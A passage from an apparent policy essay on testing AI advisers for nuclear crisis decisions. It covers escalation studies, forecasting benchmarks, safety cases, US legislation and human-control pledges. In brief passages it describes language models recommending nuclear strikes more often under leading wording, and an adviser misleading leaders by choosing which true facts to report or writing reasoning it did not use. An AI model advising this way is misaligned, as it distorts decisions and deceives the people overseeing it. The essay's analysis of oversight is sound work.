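Unlike software, a general can lose a career for giving reckless advice. That threat means little once a nuclear war has begun, but it encourages officials to be careful in the smaller crises that come before. Governments can also hold people accountable for software. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require every high-consequence military use of AI to have an identified person or chain of command with the practical ability to switch it off. This would give somebody a strong reason to test an adviser, but it would not provide any cases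 to test it on.

Human advisers' stake in survival is harder to replace. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people with no genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to decide on it. Advisers who expect to die in a war share everyone else's interest in avoiding it, so nobody has to test whether they care. But fear doesn't make them competent, and fear of being struck first can give them a reason to strike.

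Leaders can also question their advisers. They can question a language model at any hour and without rank getting in the way, but its answer may depend on how they ask. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to their escalation scenarios, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but did not rise significantly for the other five models. A threat to survival may justify different advice, and people respond to leading questions too. Still, a frightened president would want to know how much the wording of the question had affected the answer.

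The best reason for trusting human advisers is that others have watched them use their judgement for decades. This evidence is indirect, since managing a budget dispute or even a conventional war differs from managing a nuclear crisis. Lin describes a formal screening scheme, the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people for nuclear duties and then keeps checking them for signs such as money troubles, alcohol problems, criminal conduct and misuse of computer systems, but none of these checks shows whether somebody would give good advice. The programme mainly looks for reasons to remove people, which, as with simulated crises, is easier than showing that they are fit. It can work because employers have long experience of how drinking and debt affect people, whereas evaluators know much less about which small faults in a language model tend to accompany serious ones.

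Human advisers also make different mistakes, at least sometimes. Kennedy's advisers argued for days during the Cuban missile crisis. If the staff of five departments all consult the same model, the president can get the same mistaken advice from all five and take it for independent agreement.

These differences justify asking more of software than of people, though not as much more as the first premise demands. Human advice has a record of sorts in the thirteen wars and crises on Michaels's list that ended without nuclear use. That record is thin evidence, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 21 per cent, but a new AI adviser has none. Presidents can also do without the software, but not without human judgement. It therefore seems fair to ask for evidence that an AI adviser would improve on the present arrangement. This rule could keep out an adviser that really was better,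 which would be a serious loss if the world has been as lucky as Lewis and colleagues believe.

### Advice taken on trust

How much evidence an adviser needs also depends on how leaders use its advice. Suppose a president has two options and is 70 per cent confident that holding back is right, but an adviser recommends attacking. If the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the president's, the chance that holding back is right becomes

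(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

and the president should switch. If the adviser is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.61, and the president should ignore it. The tipping point is 70 per cent, the president's own level of confidence. A president who doesn't know which side of that line the adviser falls on doesn't know what to do with the recommendation.

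The president can use advice from an adviser with no track record if the adviser offers something that people can check. Suppose it points out that the adversary's alert began the day after an allied exercise started. An officer can confirm the dates, and the president can then accept the point without having to trust the adviser. People often use advice from colleagues they barely know in this way. However, an adviser could still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

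The first premise is therefore sound for advice that leaders take on trust, but too strong for advice they can check. How much they can check depends on the time available. A staff with days to spare, as in 1962, can check a great deal, but a staff with 25 minutes will have to take most of an adviser's output on trust.

### Forecasts, silent running and expert judges

Evaluators could look for a record in forecasting, where real outcomes are plentiful. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 the best language model on it had a Brier score of about 0.10, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored about 0.08. The models had already passed the typical member of the public, and the institute's trend line reached the superforecasters'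 level around the end of 2026. Political experts are an easier standard to meet. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, their predictions barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from past trends.

A good forecasting score shows that an adviser weighs evidence sensibly and doesn't overstate its confidence, both of which matter in a crisis. But ability on ordinary questions may not carry over, as the models' weaker results on military escalation in the 2026 Middle East war suggest. The score also barely registers errors about very unlikely events. If the true chance of nuclear use in some crisis is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the expected penalty is the square of the difference:

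(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

That is about a thousandth of the superforecasters' average score, even though the estimate is ten times too high. Evaluators could use a scoring rule that penalizes such errors more heavily, but they would still need thousands of comparable crises to tell the two estimates apart. Even an adviser that forecasts perfectly could give bad recommendations because it has the wrong goals.

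Silent running comes closer to the adviser's real job. Hospitals sometimes test diagnostic software this way, by having the program record its conclusions from live patient data without showing them to the doctors. A nuclear adviser could run alongside a human staff in the same way. It would receive real reports, with their gaps and contradictions, and record its answers before anyone knew the outcome, which removes the hindsight problem that spoils backtests. If it answered ten short-term questions a day, such as whether a particular submarine would leave port by Friday, it would have 3,650 scored answers after a year.

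Very few of those answers would come from a nuclear crisis. If crises between nuclear-armed states occur once every three years, a ten-year trial would cover about three, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by the end. The adviser's rejected options would remain untried, as in every other test. Silent running also cannot show how the advice affects the people who read it, because nobody reads it until afterwards. To learn that, evaluators need exercises like those proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, in which operators work with the system while tired, distracted or under pressure.

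Expert panels can judge advice on questions that no outcome will ever settle. For a fair comparison, specialists would read memos from the adviser and from human staff without knowing which was which. If they regularly preferred the adviser's memos, that would be some evidence that it gives better advice than the staff, at least in writing. The specialists would also catch options the adviser had missed and claims that were plainly wrong.

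Adding experts helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose nine experts vote on which of two recommendations is better, and their errors are independent. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, because the profession shares a mistaken theory of deterrence, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time, and a bigger panel would do even worse. A government could not tell which of these panels it had hired, because nobody knows which recommendations are correct.

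Experts can also approve of reasoning that the system did not use. Anderson and colleagues describe an image model that classified signals from pictures of their frequencies. Specialists expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes in these pictures. An off-the-shelf version trained on everyday photographs sometimes did, but it had classified the pictures as curtains. A nuclear adviser could similarly write a memo containing all the considerations a strategist hopes to see, yet have reached its recommendation for some other reason.

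### Safety arguments

When one kind of evidence is not enough, engineers often combine several in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a nuclear adviser, the main claim might be that its memos will not make war more likely. Supporting claims might be that it gets facts right, that it never recommends a strike based on a single unconfirmed warning, and that officers notice when it is wrong. Evaluators could support these claims with factual tests, simulated crises, and exercises with planted errors.

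A safety case has to show where evidence is missing. In this example, there would be no evidence to support the claim that the adviser's recommendations are good in a real crisis. The writers could then change the system so that their argument no longer needed that claim. They might limit the adviser to pointing out facts and overlooked options, and require the human staff to write their own assessment before reading the adviser's output. Prompting changes like these seems to be the most useful thing a safety case could do here.

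Combining pieces of evidence adds less when they share a weakness. Suppose evaluators begin with even odds that an adviser is good and collect four results, each three times as likely from a good adviser as from a bad one. If the results are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If all four depend on the same simulated crises being realistic, together they may be little more informative than one, and the odds could be as low as 3 to 1. A safety case that listed the four results separately would then look much stronger than it was.

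Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the hazard. The official inquiry found that those who prepared it widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. Supporters of a nuclear adviser that had performed well for a thousand days could easily make the same assumption.

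### The comparison with nuclear warheads

The US government already relies on nuclear warheads that it doesn't test in full. It last exploded one in a test in September 1992, yet the directors of its weapons laboratories assess every year whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. A supporter of AI advisers might argue that if simulation and expert judgement are good enough for assessing warheads, they should be good enough for assessing advice.

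But the laboratories have well-understood physics and a record of about a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and evaluators of crisis advice have neither. The behaviour of plutonium under pressure is difficult to calculate, but it does not depend on who is president, and scientists can measure it in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They can also check whether a new simulation program reproduces the results of the old tests.

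Physics alone would not have been enough. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, largely because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. The test exposed the mistake, which a simulation built on the same assumption would have repeated however many times they ran it.

The laboratories express their confidence partly as a ratio, M/U. M is the margin by which some part of the warhead exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and U is the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose the first stage of a weapon must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and calculations predict 8, with a combined uncertainty of 1.5. Then M is 3, U is 1.5, and the ratio is 2, which leaves room for error. M can't be calculated for crisis advice because nobody has measured how good the advice must be to prevent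 a war, and U would have to include everything unknown about the leaders on both sides.

The laboratories also try to keep warheads close to designs they exploded in tests before 1992, because confidence falls as a design moves away from those. Developers of language models, by contrast, replace their designs every few months. The warhead comparison fits a launch classifier better, because the classifier draws on both physics and a long series of launches.

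### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because of problems such as unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the difficulty of generalising from particular tests. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof. It also calls for requirements that can be tested in practice and not only in principle, a standard that a requirement such as "recommends wisely in a nuclear crisis" would fail.

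The guidebook is less helpful on older AI. It classes programs that follow human-written rules as "just software", for which standard methods are enough, and leaves the special problems of generative AI to later editions. That classification is reasonable for verification, but standard methods would not have revealed anything wrong with the weights in the KGB's VRYAN program. The guidebook is general advice for test teams, so it shouldn't be expected to specify how much evidence a president needs before acting on a recommendation.

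Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is the law that deals most directly with AI and nuclear decisions. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, gives a similar reading in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, stressing that final authorisation stays with people. Congress also saw opportunities for AI in early warning and planning. The section mentions "validation", but only in the sense of confirming that an order came from the command authorities. Because the section protects how the president's decision is carried out, and not how it is reached, a president could base that decision entirely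 on an untested program's advice without breaching it.

Two outside proposals cover the advice itself in more detail. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls for a standard risk assessment covering false statements by models, excessive trust by users, and attacks on the software. Its author ranks decision support and early warning as riskier than modelling how warheads age, and wants stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, urges every nuclear-armed state to hold independent reviews of how its systems could contribute to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Its author, Isabelle Williams, warns that the old assumption that technologies can be adequately tested may no longer hold. Both proposals would help governments find dangerous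 uses of AI, but neither appears to specify what evidence would be enough to approve an adviser.

Gillibrand's bill comes closer. It lists nuclear command among the high-consequence uses that the defence secretary can designate. Before the Pentagon put such a system into operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had undergone realistic testing "sufficient to assess performance" under expected operational conditions. No system that recommends a response to a nuclear crisis could meet a strict reading of that requirement, because nobody can reproduce those conditions, but a few weeks of simulated crises would satisfy a loose one. The bill also qualifies its requirements with "as appropriate to the application", which makes the loose reading easier to defend.

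The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that military AI works in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The committee also wants a central record of failures and near-misses. Such a record would help in validating AI advisers, because cases like the false report about the Chinese ship are some of the only real evidence of how AI advice goes wrong in a confrontation.

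### What the pledges of human control cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these pledges, whose wording varies a good deal. India has promised that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. The United States repeated a version of this promise in May 2026.

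The word "informing" could extend these three pledges to advice, but a human who only passes on a program's output is still involved in informing the president. Lin imagines an automated chain that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied. Governments have not agreed on what counts as human involvement, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds limited clarity even on what "human control" means. The pledges govern who makes the decision, so a state could keep them all while relying on an adviser that had never passed a relevant test.

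### Three policies

Governments that want a rule for AI advice have three main options. They could bar all AI from recommending nuclear action, bar only generative systems, or allow any system on tasks where evaluators can test it. The table applies each rule to three of the tasks discussed earlier.

| Task | Bar all AI recommendations | Bar generative systems | Allow testable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
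| Detecting a launch | Any system | Rule-based systems and classifiers | Any system that passes |
| Inferring intent | Any system | Rule-based systems and classifiers | None |
| Recommending a response | None | Rule-based systems and classifiers | None |

A bar on all AI recommendations has partial support in Congress. Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, although it would let AI support recommendations in general. The Nautilus Institute's engineering paper proposes keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. The validation argument supports a bar on recommendations wherever leaders would take them on trust, whether they come from rule-based programs or chatbots. One drawback is that leaders would lose an adviser that might have noticed an option everyone else missed. A more serious one is that the bar would be easy to get round, because a program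 could put the chance of an imminent attack at 90 per cent without making a recommendation, and that estimate could push a president towards launching as strongly as any recommendation.

Shanahan's view that language models are unfit for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions comes closest to a case for barring only generative systems. Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply, since a buyer can usually tell whether a product writes text. The validation argument gives it some support, because evaluators learn less from backtests and behavioural tests about language models than about simpler programs. But the argument doesn't support leaving rule-based systems and classifiers free to infer intent and recommend responses. Under this rule, a government could still buy a modern VRYAN, but it would lose generative tools for jobs that people can check, such as translating intercepted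 messages or finding a paragraph in an old treaty.

Lin most clearly supports deciding task by task whether to rely on AI. He considers AI less risky when people can compare its output with a clear ground truth, and less suited to judging intent or recommending courses of action. His other signs of lower risk include small stakes, similar commercial uses, enough time for human review, and the ability to carry on if the AI fails. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context. She also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors. Engineers could test that use thoroughly by breaking sensors on purpose and checking whether the program detects the fault.

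The validation argument fits this policy best, since test cases are missing for particular tasks, not for particular kinds of software. The policy is also stricter than a bar on recommendations, because it keeps untested estimates of intent away from leaders. Its main drawback is that it withholds help on the hardest questions, where human judgement may be poor too. Governments could reduce this drawback by letting software contribute facts and overlooked options on those questions, provided people had time to check them and nobody treated the output as a verdict.

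Officials would still have to decide how much testing is enough, and a task can look more testable than it is. In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the signals a real attack would produce. That depends on what data the AI received. Officers exposed the error by checking directly with the sensor sites, and software with its own connection to those sites might have done the same. But a classifier that received only the tape's data could have passed every launch test and still reported an attack. Evaluators would therefore need to test the whole path from the sensors to the screen before counting launch detection as a tested task.
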